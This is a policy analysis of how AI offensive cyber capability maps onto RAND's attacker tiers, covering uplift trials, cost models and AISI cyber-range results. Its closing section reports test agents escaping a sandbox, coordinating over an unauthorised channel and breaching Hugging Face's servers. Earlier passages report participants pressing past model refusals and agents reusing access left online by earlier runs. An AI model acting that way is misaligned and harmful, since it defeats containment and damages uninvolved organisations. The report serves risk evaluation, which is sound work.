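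The untiered list in Irregular's *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* gives the clearest description of the hypothetical model. It puts finding and exploiting flaws under "infection vectors", where the model is strong, and avoiding detection, keeping long-term access and leaving few traces under "operational security", where the model is weak. The list leaves out planning and orchestration because they are not unique to cybersecurity, so two models with the same entries could still differ greatly in how well they run a whole attack.

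### Why the verdicts differ

RAND's categories are based on the assumption that attackers with more skill also have more staff and money. With the hypothetical model, though, an attacker can buy one rare skill for $500 while their other abilities stay almost the same. The model will therefore rate highly on a scale that measures that skill, but it may barely change the attacker's rating on a scale that measures the whole operation.

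Money and skill are also harder to separate in a model than in a person. UK AISI found that AI agents can solve harder tasks when a test allows them more computing. The same model could perform at practitioner level on a small computing budget and at expert level on a large one. An "expert-level" rating is therefore incomplete unless it states how much computing the model used.

Another cause is confusion about whether a label describes the ability of the model, the person it helps, or the two working together. UK AISI uses "technical non-expert" both for its lowest level of task difficulty and for a type of person in its template for arguing that a system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk. One example in the template is a system that helps a technical non-expert find and exploit flaws in critical national infrastructure. A model that can only do technical non-expert tasks would be of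 almost no use to that person, who needs help with work far above their own level.

The combined ability of a person and a model also depends on how well their skills fit together, so it cannot be worked out from their tiers alone. Golden Gate Institute's *AI Capability Levels* distinguishes narrow technical skills, such as constructing an exploit, from broad agentic skills, which involve more open-ended work. The hypothetical model has the narrow skills. A beginner who uses it gets into the network, does not know what to do next, and loses access within two days. A criminal crew that is good at hiding but poor at finding flaws could get in with the same exploit and stay for months.

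A model can make experts more productive without enabling novices to carry out attacks they couldn't manage before. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (Rodriguez, Popa et al., 2025) calls the first effect throughput uplift and the second capability uplift. Suppose ten experts each go from 2 successful attacks a year to 20, which adds 180 attacks. Suppose also that 1,000 novices each gain a 5 per cent chance of carrying out one, which adds about 50. If there were 10,000 novices, they would add about 500, more than the experts. A policymaker would need to know how many people at each skill level are willing to attack, and none of these scales provides that number.

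### A profile instead of a tier

One remedy is to describe the attacker attribute by attribute instead of translating into a single tier. The table applies Zhang's scheme to two OC3 cases from earlier: the crew of eight criminals with four months and $600,000, and the senior researcher who copies her employer's weights over a weekend for $500. Tier 1 is the lowest.

| Attribute | Lowest and highest tiers | Crew of eight | Senior researcher |
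|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication (with AI) | Uses existing products; redefines what is possible | Not specified | 4, if she can alter weights herself |
| Prior domain knowledge (of hacking) | Uninformed; authoritative | 4 | 1 or 2 |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a small cluster; an institution of 100 or more | 2 | 1 |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources; large, sustained facilities | 3 | 2, because of her access |
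| Financial capacity | Under $1,000; over $10 million | 3 | 1 |
| Time horizon | Under 24 hours; over six months | 4 | 2 |

RAND puts both cases in OC3, but they differ on all five attributes for which the examples give enough information. A defender can also use the profile to see where each attacker is weak. The researcher depends on her existing access, which the company can restrict. The crew has no such access but has months to try different ways in.

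Zhang supports separate attributes with a comparison from finance. Scores from six agencies that rate companies on environmental, social and governance issues had correlations between 0.38 and 0.71, partly because the agencies assessed different things. A common list of attributes would show whether AI evaluators disagreed about the attacker or about the model, but it would not make them agree about which attackers matter.

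The scheme is less useful at the top, where it loses the distinction between OC4 and OC5 that a developer needs when choosing between SL4 and SL5. Its highest tiers begin at 100 people, $10 million and six months. An operation at the OC4 ceiling is on the edge of the top tier for people and money, and well within it for time. An OC5 operation with ten times the people and a hundred times the money rates no higher on any of the three. Zhang calls the top financial tier preliminary because there is little data on such operations.

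None of the six attributes covers an attacker's ability to stay hidden. Time horizon measures how long an attacker keeps trying, so a patient group that defenders catch on its second day can still be in the top tier. There is also no separate attribute for state powers, such as legal cover and the interception of communications.

Careful readers can also disagree about individual tiers. Zhang's worked example gives a five-person criminal group with "rented infrastructure" a 3 for that attribute. Tier 3 describes infrastructure that the actor owns and controls, while tier 1 includes computing that anyone can buy, so a reader who followed the definitions closely might choose 1 or 2. The profile at least confines the disagreement to one attribute, whereas two readers who disagreed about whether a group was OC2 or OC3 might not know why.

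### Which stages become cheaper

Google DeepMind's approach starts with the attack. Rodriguez and colleagues argue that the main danger is that attack stages that used to demand a lot of time, money or skill will come to need far less. They compare their method to measuring inflation, in which statisticians track the price of a basket of goods. In place of goods, the method uses typical attacks, each divided into stages from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective.

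Rodriguez and colleagues analysed more than 12,000 cases of people trying to use AI in cyber attacks and derived seven typical attack patterns. They identified the bottlenecks in each pattern using records of real incidents and experts' estimates of relative cost. The next step is to test whether a model makes those bottlenecks easier to overcome, by measuring how long it takes, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user needs and how easily it can repeat the work on other targets. The results feed into a "cost differential score" for the model.

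The invented figures below illustrate the idea for the hypothetical model, using the hours of skilled work that a competent criminal group needs for two attacks.

| Stage | Covert theft, without the model | Covert theft, with it | Quick ransom attack, without the model | Quick ransom attack, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find a flaw and write an exploit | 600 | 60 | 600 | 60 |
| Break in | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
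| Stay hidden and search the network | 300 | 300 | 0 | 0 |
| Copy or encrypt the data | 50 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Total | 1,000 | 460 | 700 | 160 |

The model cuts the cost of the theft by 54 per cent and the cost of the ransom attack by 77 per cent. This result is easier for a policymaker to use than the label "expert-level", because it implies that quick attacks will probably increase more than long ones, and that hospitals may need faster ways to limit damage as well as better ways to find intruders.

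The calculation also shows that finding zero-days, though impressive, is a bottleneck only where easier routes are closed. If the group could get in with a stolen password after 20 hours of work, it would not need a new flaw, and the model would save it no work.

Combining the attacks into one score brings back some of the problems of a single scale. If the ransom attack has a weight of 70 per cent and the theft 30 per cent, the average saving is 70 per cent. Reversing the weights gives 61 per cent. Weights based on past attacks may also miss an attack that becomes common because AI has made it cheap.

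Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge that cost estimates for a stage are subjective and depend on context. They also found that existing tests concentrate on exploiting flaws and often neglect evasion and persistence, the stages where the hypothetical model is weak. An evaluator with no test for those stages might record no saving when the saving is unknown.

The table's figures also apply only to a competent group. A novice could not have found the flaw in 600 hours or even 6,000, so there is no sensible baseline from which to calculate a percentage. The profile is still needed to specify the attacker. The two remedies therefore work better together, because the profile identifies what the attacker lacks and the hours for each stage show whether the model supplies it.

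At least one developer's policy, Meta's April 2026 framework, already uses this kind of comparison. The cyber passage that Zhang quotes from it refers to finding what human expert teams would need a month or more to find, at significantly lower cost or in less time. The hypothetical model would probably meet that part of the threshold, even though it is bad at hiding.

### The case for keeping a single scale

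The five OC levels are easy to remember, and a contract can require protection against, for example, OC3. Zhang's attributes allow 12,500 combinations of tiers, which a regulator would have to sort into a few classes before writing a rule. Those classes would amount to a new scale. Separate attributes also let a developer emphasize the ones where its model looks harmless.

Anyone who reduces an uneven skill profile to one tier has to decide how to weigh the skills. The hypothetical model ranks near the top if rated by its strongest skill and near the bottom if rated by its weakest. The weakest skill is the better guide if the model has to carry out a long attack alone, because failure at any stage ends the attack. If people with the missing skills can use the model, its strongest skill is the better guide.

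OpenAI's Critical threshold partly follows the second approach, because meeting either of its two conditions is enough to reach it. This approach is safer for a model on public sale, since some buyers will know how to hide in a network. But it will also lead developers to restrict some models that would do little harm in most people's hands, and defenders who want to find flaws in their own software will lose access too.

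The policymaker can keep all three labels if she adds the information they omit. Her note on the hypothetical model might read: "The model finds and exploits new flaws at an expert level, for about $500 each. It cannot stay hidden for more than two days without skilled help. It is most useful to criminal groups that already know how to work inside a network."

As that note also shows, a model labelled "expert-level" and High can change what an OC3 attacker can do, although the three labels describe different dangers. If criminal groups can buy new flaws for $500 each, RAND's low 2024 score for OC3's access to zero-days at scale is out of date. A security plan based on that score would still name OC3 as the attacker to stop, but it would need stronger defences against unknown flaws.

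## How to test whether AI lifts a person into a higher tier

The policymaker's note predicts which attackers the model would help most. To check a prediction like this, researchers have to give a model to people and measure what they can do with it. To establish that AI lifts people into a higher tier, researchers must show that people from a known tier can do with AI what only the next tier can do without it.

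That is harder than showing uplift. Suppose four groups try the same attack, with these invented completion rates.

| Group | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10% | 30% |
| Technical people | 40% | 50% |

AI adds 20 percentage points for novices, twice what it adds for technical people. But novices with AI still finish less often than technical people without it, so they have not reached the higher tier on this task. The test also needs a task that technical people finish much more often than novices when neither group has AI. If 38 per cent of novices could finish it unaided, a gain of 2 points would bring them level with unaided technical people, but would be weak evidence that AI had lifted them into a higher tier.

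Even a clear result would measure only skill, which is one part of RAND's operational capacity (OC) categories. OC1 includes both complete beginners and people with limited professional experience, so AI could improve a beginner's skill a great deal without moving them into a higher category.

### Choices that can change the result

Researchers have to sort participants by skill before anyone uses AI. A hacking contest on the training platform Hack The Box shows why. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* (2026) reports that 958 human-only teams and 120 teams with AI agents each attempted at least one of its 36 challenges. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times that of the human-only teams overall, but only 1.69 times among the top 5 per cent.

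The contest results are not enough to show that AI helps weaker hackers most. Teams chose whether to enter with AI, and perhaps keener or better-equipped people did so. The contest also ranked teams by results that AI had already affected, so a team may have reached the top 5 per cent because of its agent.

The control group needs the resources that real attackers would have without AI. If its members cannot use the internet, part of the AI group's advantage will come from information that real attackers could look up anyway. If they can use the internet, some may secretly use AI, which would make the measured uplift too small.

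*Script Kiddie Uplift* compared novices who had code assistance with novices who had only the internet. (A script kiddie is an unskilled attacker who runs other people's tools.) In 101 attempts by 38 people, those with code assistance completed 0.88 more steps on average (95 per cent confidence interval 0.16 to 1.71).

The small study could detect an effect partly because it counted completed steps, whereas a pass-or-fail score treats someone who stops just before the end the same as someone who never starts. But a gain of 0.88 steps is hard to interpret as a change of tier, especially if the extra progress comes early in the attack and nobody gets past a later step.

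The time limit also affects the result. With a short limit, AI may raise the completion rate simply by saving time, whereas a longer limit would let some of the control group catch up. A long trial also gives people time to learn. *Can AI Lower the Barrier to Cybersecurity?* (Schachner and Wachter, 2026) is a case study of how an AI agent framework affects novices' entry into hacking exercises. It can show how people work with the tool but cannot measure uplift as a randomised trial can.

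### RAND's trial of 157 people

UK AISI commissioned RAND to run a randomised trial on attackers below expert level. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, in which 157 participants attempted hacking challenges between September 2025 and January 2026. The challenges covered network operations, attacks on operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws.

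Half the participants had AI. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 3.7, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants used them as chatbots, so they had to carry out the models' suggestions themselves. Participants had eight hours.

The researchers compared two skill tiers, novices and technical participants. Some of the technical participants had a background in cybersecurity, but this tier is well below the experienced professionals in RAND's OC3. The main measure was whether participants completed any of three attack chains, each a series of questions that took them through an attack from beginning to end.

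| Result | Novices | Technical participants |
|---|---|---|
| Change in completion of the easiest chain with AI | +18 percentage points | +5 percentage points |
| Speed with AI, among people who completed a challenge | 2.2 times faster | 1.4 times faster |
| Harder chains | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI | Almost nobody finished, with or without AI |

The uplift in completing the attack chains was generally not statistically significant in either tier. The difference in novices' speed was not significant either, and it can also mislead because it includes only people who finished, and AI may change who finishes. If AI helps some slow participants finish, their times lower the AI group's average speed.

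Novices gained most on the first questions in each chain. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that AI gave people some basic skills, motivation to continue, or both. The pattern agrees with the extra steps in *Script Kiddie Uplift* and suggests that a chatbot could get more beginners started without getting many of them to the end.

Safeguards also affected the results. Half of the participants with AI met at least one refusal, and a fifth (about 16 people) needed three or more follow-ups after being refused. An attacker who had stolen the weights could remove these safeguards, so the trial may understate how much the same models could help such an attacker.

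### What "no significant uplift" allows

A result can fail to reach significance because AI does little or because the trial is too small. We can estimate the smallest difference that a trial would probably detect with this formula:

smallest difference ≈ 2.8 × √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

Here p₁ and p₂ are the completion rates without and with AI, and n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups. The factor 2.8 gives the trial an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level.

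The estimates below assume that the two tiers were the same size, with about 39 people in each half of each tier. They also assume that 20 per cent of the people in a comparison would finish the easiest chain without AI. The last row needs a separate figure for technical participants, and 40 per cent seems reasonable.

| Comparison | People in each group | Smallest difference the trial would probably detect |
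|---|---|---|
| All participants, with and without AI | about 78 | 20 points |
| One tier, with and without AI | about 39 | 29 points |
| Novices' uplift minus technical participants' uplift | about 39 | 42 points |

If only a third of the participants were novices, the smallest detectable uplift for them would be 35 points. It would also be larger if more people could finish without AI. When completion rates are near 50 per cent, it is about 32 points for a tier of equal size.

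On these assumptions, the 95 per cent interval around the novices' 18-point uplift runs from about −2 to +38 points. AI could have no effect, or it could nearly triple the share of novices who finish, from 20 to 58 per cent. If the true uplift were exactly 18 points, a trial of this size would fail to detect it more than half the time. An 80 per cent chance of detecting it would require about 96 novices in each group.

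The evidence that novices gain more than technical people is weaker still. The difference between the two uplifts is 13 points, with an interval from about −16 to +42. A trial designed to detect a 13-point difference would need roughly 410 people in each of the four groups, or more than 1,600 in total. Aguirre and colleagues describe the evidence for higher uplift among novices as limited.

The harder chains give stronger evidence against a large effect, because almost everyone failed them. But even if none of the 39 novices with AI had finished, their true success rate could have been as high as 7 per cent, which would still matter if many novices tried.

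The harder chains cannot show whether novices moved up to the technical tier, because technical participants almost never finished them either. Only the easiest chain could show this, and the trial could have missed a substantial uplift on it.

### The same challenges with AI agents

RAND returned to the challenges with newer AI in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026). The study used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, which can write and run code itself. With Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, the agent solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them together cost less than $20.

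The researchers used simple prompts that contained no meaningful knowledge of hacking, and intervened only a little, when a process hung. They concluded that people without cyber expertise who could install Claude Code could solve even the harder challenges with the AI available in April 2026. They also thought it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices could exploit many unpatched systems very soon, if not already.

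At least three things changed between the two studies.

| | Trial, September 2025 to January 2026 | Follow-up, published June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 2025 models from three developers | Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6 |
| Form of help | Chatbots that advised a person | An agent that carried out the attack |
| Comparison | People with AI against people without it | AI agents against the earlier participants |

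The follow-up therefore does not show how much of the improvement came from better models and how much from running them as agents. Separating the two would require running the 2025 models as agents on the same challenges and giving people the 2026 models as chatbots. If the 2025 models also succeeded as agents, that would mean AI could already do more in 2025 than the trial's chatbot results indicated.

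The researchers also did not randomly assign new participants. RAND's researchers knew the challenges and could tell when a process had hung. Some novices might fail to install the agent, or give up when it stopped responding. Sperisen and colleagues acknowledge that some non-technical users may find installation daunting, but note that chatbots can help.

A new trial could be small if the effect is as large as the follow-up suggests. With ten novices in each group, eight successes with the agent and none without it would occur by chance less than once in a thousand trials. The trial would mainly measure what share of ordinary people can get the agent working.

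Even without that trial, the follow-up strongly supports the narrower claim that these attacks no longer require a skilled person. The agent did the work that almost everyone in the trial found too difficult, so a novice's lack of hacking skill should matter much less. For such a task, skill tiers may no longer help predict who succeeds.

It is harder to say which tier the agent has lifted them into. Technical participants could not complete the harder chains, so an agent that can has outperformed them on these tasks. But the trial had no expert group, so it doesn't show how far above them the agent is. *Position* (Wei, Paskov and colleagues, 2025) argues that comparisons between AI and people need more rigorous and transparent human baselines. For this trial, RAND could ask experienced professionals to attempt the same chains without AI and record how long they take.

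One model in the study also used progress that a different model had made earlier, which saved it time and money. In a real system, an attacker's agent could similarly exploit what an earlier intruder left behind. Starting from another model's progress also complicates the measurement, because the run then understates the work needed from scratch.

The challenges had no active defenders, and Sperisen and colleagues call for tests that include people who can detect and counter an attack. The agents they used are also no longer the latest. In December 2026, UK AISI said that two OpenAI models had broken into a hardened simulated company network on their own (Zorz, *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, 2026).

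### From ability to expected harm

A completion rate does not tell a policymaker how many attacks to expect or how much damage they would do. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, tried to estimate this with nine risk models, one for each of nine types of attack. They range from phishing by OC1 attackers to espionage by OC5 attackers. Each model combines four factors:

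expected annual loss = number of attackers × attempts per attacker per year × chance of success × damage per success

Murray and colleagues first estimated each factor for attackers without useful AI, using government, police and industry data, case studies and expert review. They then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI model that could complete a given task on one of two hacking benchmarks. Cybench has 40 capture-the-flag tasks, and BountyBench has 40 real flaws from programmes that pay people to report them.

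The models break an attack into steps using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and assume that the attacker must succeed at every included step. Experts estimate the chance of success at each step given success at the one before it, and the models multiply these chances to get the overall chance that the attack succeeds.

One of the nine models covers ransomware attacks on small businesses by OC3 groups. The attackers break in through an internet-facing application, steal data and encrypt the victim's files. They can then demand money to unlock the files and to keep the stolen data private. The example below uses invented figures and reduces the attack to three steps to show how the calculation works.

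| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of groups | 200 | 240 | 1.2 times |
| Attempts per group per year | 10 | 15 | 1.5 times |
| Chance of breaking in | 20% | 25% | 1.25 times |
| Chance of then stealing the data | 50% | 60% | 1.2 times |
| Chance of then encrypting the files | 50% | 60% | 1.2 times |
| Damage per successful attack | $250,000 | $300,000 | 1.2 times |
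| Expected annual loss | $25 million | about $97 million | 3.9 times |

No single factor rises by more than half, but the expected loss nearly quadruples. The chance of completing all three steps rises from 5 to 9 per cent, which alone would bring the loss to $45 million. Most of the increase therefore comes from changes in how many groups attack, how often they attack and how much each success costs, and an uplift trial measures none of these.

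Nine cybersecurity experts supplied the estimates for the ransomware model in a Delphi process, in which they first gave estimates separately, then discussed them, and then gave final ones. The model had ten factors and five benchmark tasks for each, so every expert made about 50 best guesses, each with a lowest and a highest plausible value and a level of confidence. Murray and colleagues had approached 43 experts to find nine who would take part.

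The experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. Their disagreement about quantities grew as the benchmark tasks became harder. One expert's estimate with AI was a third of the baseline without AI, possibly because the expert had overlooked the baseline.

A simulation then combines the estimates. It repeatedly picks one expert, draws a value for each factor from that expert's range, and calculates the loss. A high upper limit can have a large effect, because for quantities the model uses a distribution with this mean:

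mean = (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

If the most likely number of groups is 200 but the limits are 100 and 1,500, the mean is 400, twice the most likely value. In the ransomware model, the experts' mean estimate of total risk was above the middle half of the simulated results.

Doing this for all nine models would have required thousands of estimates, so Murray and colleagues also used a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They gave it descriptions of five imaginary experts to get a range of views, and one human expert checked its estimates for implausible values.

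On the ransomware model, the language model's probabilities were within 6 per cent of the human experts' on average and never more than 15 per cent away. Its estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower than theirs. The human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk could be more than ten times the language model's.

This matters most for the other eight models, for which there are no uplift estimates from human experts to compare. If the language model's estimates were similarly low there, it may have understated the increase in risk, at least by the experts' standards. The experts could also be wrong, since the comparison measures agreement between two sets of guesses rather than accuracy.

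Murray and colleagues advise against using their exact numbers for decisions. In seven of the nine risk models, AI available in late 2025 increased the estimated risk. Neither low-tier nor high-tier attackers consistently benefited more from AI. These estimates therefore don't clearly support RAND's weak evidence that AI helps novices more, though they cover far more than skill.

### How the models use RAND's categories

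Murray and colleagues recognise that RAND's categories grade operations rather than attackers, but say they map easily onto attackers. They define an OC3 actor as one that would perform "at most OC3 level operations".

This works for a model of one attack type, as long as the modeller counts only attempts of that type. Counting everything an OC3 group does, including its mass emails, would add many operations to the ransomware model that were not OC3 ransomware attacks.

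Double counting is a bigger problem when a person moves up a tier. Suppose AI enables 40 OC2 hackers to run OC3 ransomware operations. Under the definition, they are now OC3 actors, so they should be added to the number of attackers in the OC3 model and removed from the OC2 models. Anyone who adds the nine models together without making that change will count them twice.

The change also makes a tier's average ability harder to interpret. If the 40 newcomers are less competent than established OC3 groups, they could lower the average chance of success even though AI improves everyone's skill. Total risk would still rise because there would be more attackers, but someone looking only at the average might think AI had made no difference.

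Two pairs of models come closer to measuring a lift, but they vary the target instead of the attacker. One pair covers OC3 groups attacking small and large companies, and the other covers OC4 groups attacking small and large infrastructure sites. They can show whether AI lets the same class of attacker reach better-defended targets. To show that AI lifts OC2 attackers into OC3, Murray and colleagues would need to compare OC2 attackers with AI to OC3 attackers without it, against the same target.

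### Whether attackers will use the ability

Even a perfect uplift trial would not show whether attackers want the help. Lukošiūtė and Swanda (2025) argue in *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* that risk depends on whether attackers adopt a model as well as on what it can do. A tool is more attractive to attackers if it cuts their costs, lets them attack more victims, requires little expertise or helps them avoid defences.

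Phishing is the main example. Language models can write fluent emails cheaply, so we might have expected many more phishing attacks after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. But the FBI's complaint centre saw no notable increase in reports in 2023. An industry group recorded a gradual rise until March 2023, then a sudden drop, which it attributed to the closure of a free service for registering web addresses. This suggests that the supply of cheap web addresses limited the number of attacks more than the work of writing emails did.

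Scammers may not even want better writing. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite Cormac Herley's argument that scammers deliberately write obvious scams because only the most gullible people reply. If he is right, a trial that scored emails by how convincing they were would give higher scores to the kind of email these scammers avoid writing. However, slow adoption could also explain the phishing figures, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda acknowledge, and the figures end before AI agents became widely available.

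Later evidence shows that attackers do use AI, including for harder work. IT-Online's *What Anthropic learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyberthreats* (2026) reprints Anthropic's findings on 832 accounts the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About 67 per cent used AI to prepare attacks, for example by writing malware, but only 6.5 per cent used it to move through a network after breaking in.

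The share of these attackers that Anthropic rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33 per cent in the first half of the period to 56 per cent in the second. AI-assisted phishing became less common while the use of AI inside compromised networks grew, which fits the view that writing emails was not the main bottleneck. But the data cover one company's banned accounts, and only those with enough detail to analyse. They do not show how many attacks succeeded, or what the same people would have done without AI.

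The risk models address part of the objection because they include the number of attackers and how often they attack. An expert who thinks criminals have no use for a capability can leave those numbers unchanged, however well AI performs on a benchmark, so Lukošiūtė and Swanda's phishing example would lead to a small estimate.

Murray and colleagues assume in their models that every attacker in a scenario uses AI fully and has unrestricted access to its dangerous capabilities, rather than estimating how many attackers adopt it. Their results therefore describe what could happen after complete adoption, and the loss in any particular year could be much lower.

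A modeller could add adoption as another factor. In the ransomware example, AI raises the annual loss by about $72 million. If only a quarter of that increase had happened so far, the loss would be about $43 million instead of $97 million. The share would have to reflect how active the adopters are, since a few active criminal groups could account for more of the increase than hundreds of curious beginners. A modeller cannot estimate this share from Anthropic's figures, because they do not include attackers who use other companies' models or no AI at all.

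## How to grade an AI agent against human attackers

An uplift trial measures what people can do with a model's help. When an agent carries out most of the attack itself, the skill of the person who started it matters much less, so an evaluator might assign a tier to the agent instead. Because RAND's categories describe operations, "this agent operates at OC3" has to mean something like "against similar targets, this agent achieves about what ten experienced professionals could achieve in several months with up to $1 million."

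### What it would take to show this

As in an uplift trial, evaluators need a target that separates the tiers, which here means a network that OC3 teams usually get into and OC2 hackers usually do not.

The network also needs people defending it. An operation that lasts months normally has to stay hidden, and an empty network cannot test that.

Limits on time and money are harder to set fairly. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that one long simulated attack by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6 costs about $85. At that price, OC3's $1 million buys more than 11,000 attempts. Unless defenders notice and respond to the failures, an agent that succeeds in one of every thousand independent attempts would almost certainly succeed at least once, so giving it the same budget as human attackers heavily favours the agent.

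The human comparison is the largest expense. By definition, a full OC3 operation can cost $1 million, so five human teams could cost $5 million. If three of the five succeeded, the 95 per cent confidence interval for their success rate would run from about 15 to 95 per cent, so almost any agent would look comparable to the human teams. A single OC4 team could cost $10 million. Human baselines are affordable for OC1 and OC2, but policymakers worry least about those tiers.

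Evaluators also have to run the agent many times, starting fresh each time, because successes that build on one another are weaker evidence than independent ones. Keeping the runs independent is difficult. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of seven models on two simulated networks in July 2026, with access to the open internet. One agent left accounts and instructions online, and later agents found and used them. RAND's agent study, described earlier, had a similar problem.

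In some of those 122 runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to treat the task as impossible to solve within the rules, so failures in those runs are weak evidence about the agent's ability.

### The 32-step range

UK AISI has built part of the test that an OC3 claim would need. Its cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines, divided into four sections. According to The Decoder, the agent starts without any passwords and must reach a protected database. The attack has 32 steps, and an agent may use up to 100 million tokens.

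UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* estimates that people would need 20 hours to complete the range. AISI's July post gives the same figure for a human expert. Both posts present the figure as an estimate, but neither explains how AISI made it or whether anyone was timed attempting the range. The estimate therefore deserves less weight than the times for AISI's shorter tasks, because more than a third of those times come from people's attempts.

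| Reported | Model | Result on the range |
|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | No completions, 16 steps on average |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 completions in 10 attempts, 22 steps on average |
| May 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 completions in 10 attempts |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 3 completions in 10 attempts |
| July 2026 | GLM-5.2, an open-weight model | About as far as Claude Opus 4.5 |
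| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 | Nearly all the steps, as The Decoder describes AISI's chart |

Ten attempts are too few to rank models with similar success rates. For 3 completions in 10 attempts, the 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 per cent. If both versions of Mythos Preview had a true success rate near 45 per cent, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 3 completions, as between their scores of 3 and 6, in about a quarter of comparisons. UK AISI's first published figure for GPT-5.5 was 2 completions in 10 attempts.

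Results on a second range, Cooling Tower, are better evidence that the newer version had improved. UK AISI reports that the newer version completed this range, which centres on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had completed it before.

Neither range had active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty. The attacks also began with access to the network already gained. AISI concluded in April that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own, but said it could not tell whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones. The hardened range from the previous section, which two OpenAI models broke into, was a separate, later test.

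UK AISI's other measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, in expert working time, that a model completes with a chosen reliability. Evaluators run a model on many tasks with known or estimated human times, then estimate the task length at which it would succeed 80 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task.

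In November 2025, UK AISI estimated that the horizon was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends, but the margin is unknown because only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time. With more tokens, models succeed so often that UK AISI cannot calculate a horizon.

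### Why 20 expert hours do not give a category

Twenty hours is two and a half working days, which fits OC1's "several days". The other facts about the range point elsewhere.

| Element | On the 32-step range | Closest RAND category |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 hours for an expert | OC1 |
| Computing cost | About $85 for one run with Claude Opus 4.6 | OC1 |
| Skill | An expert's | OC2 or higher |
| Access | Already inside the network | More than an outsider has in OC1 to OC3 |
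| Staying hidden | Not needed | None |

OC1's attacker has only "some limited professional expertise". Such a person might need 200 hours for work that takes an expert 20, or might never finish. If the expert is paid, say, $100 an hour, the work costs $2,000, which is over OC1's budget.

RAND's categories are cumulative, so if a broadly capable OC2 hacker can finish the range, attackers in the higher categories should be able to as well. In that case, an agent that finishes it has matched OC2 at this kind of work. The agent may be far better than that, but the range is too easy to show it.

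The cost of repeated attempts makes an agent's category even less clear. Suppose an agent costs $85 per run and completes the range 3 times in 10. Nine independent runs cost $765 and have a 96 per cent chance of at least one completion. An amateur with OC1's $1,000 budget could buy a result that would otherwise take an expert. The operation belongs in OC1 if graded by its resources, but in a higher category if graded by its results. RAND could define its categories by resources because human attackers' resources are a fair guide to their results.

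### Two real operations

Real attacks may also help place an AI agent in a tier, since they have real targets and sometimes real defenders. In November 2025, Anthropic reported an espionage campaign that it linked to a state, and it named the actor GTG-1002. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) records that the campaign compromised government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. People set the strategy and directed the final removal of data. Claude, Anthropic's model, did much of the work in between, including exploring victims' networks and deciding what to examine next.

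Irregular's *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks* notes that the people involved chose the targets, checked the model's output and made the key decisions. The checking mattered because the model sometimes reported flaws that did not exist.

Neither account gives the number of people, their budget or how long they worked on each victim. The link to a state is not enough for an OC4 rating, because capable states also run small operations. OC3 is probably the best fit for the attacks that succeeded, though OC4 is possible if the group relied on state powers. If four people with Claude did the work of ten professionals, the operation would fall between OC2 and OC3 by headcount but at OC3 by the amount of work done. RAND's definitions do not settle which measure is right.

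AI agents carried out the attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, with no human attackers involved. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models' hacking abilities on ExploitGym, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. Agents got out, and between 11 and 13 July they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained production credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also gained administrator-level control of one group of connected machines.

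OpenAI describes these actions as unintended. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI agents, found that roughly 1,200 agents had set up an unauthorised way to exchange messages. About 700 of them joined the attack.

This victim did have defenders. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's AI-assisted monitoring detected the intrusion, and the company cut off the agents' access on 13 July. It found no sign that the attackers tampered with the public models or datasets. The defence was far from ideal, since the agents moved through several internal systems over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach staff within minutes on any day.

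The agents found previously unknown flaws both in the software meant to contain them and in Hugging Face's systems. In RAND's scores, the ability to find such flaws is one of the main differences between OC2 and OC3. The agents had none of the state powers that define OC4. Based on what they achieved, "comparable to OC3, external" is a reasonable label, although the operation involved no people.

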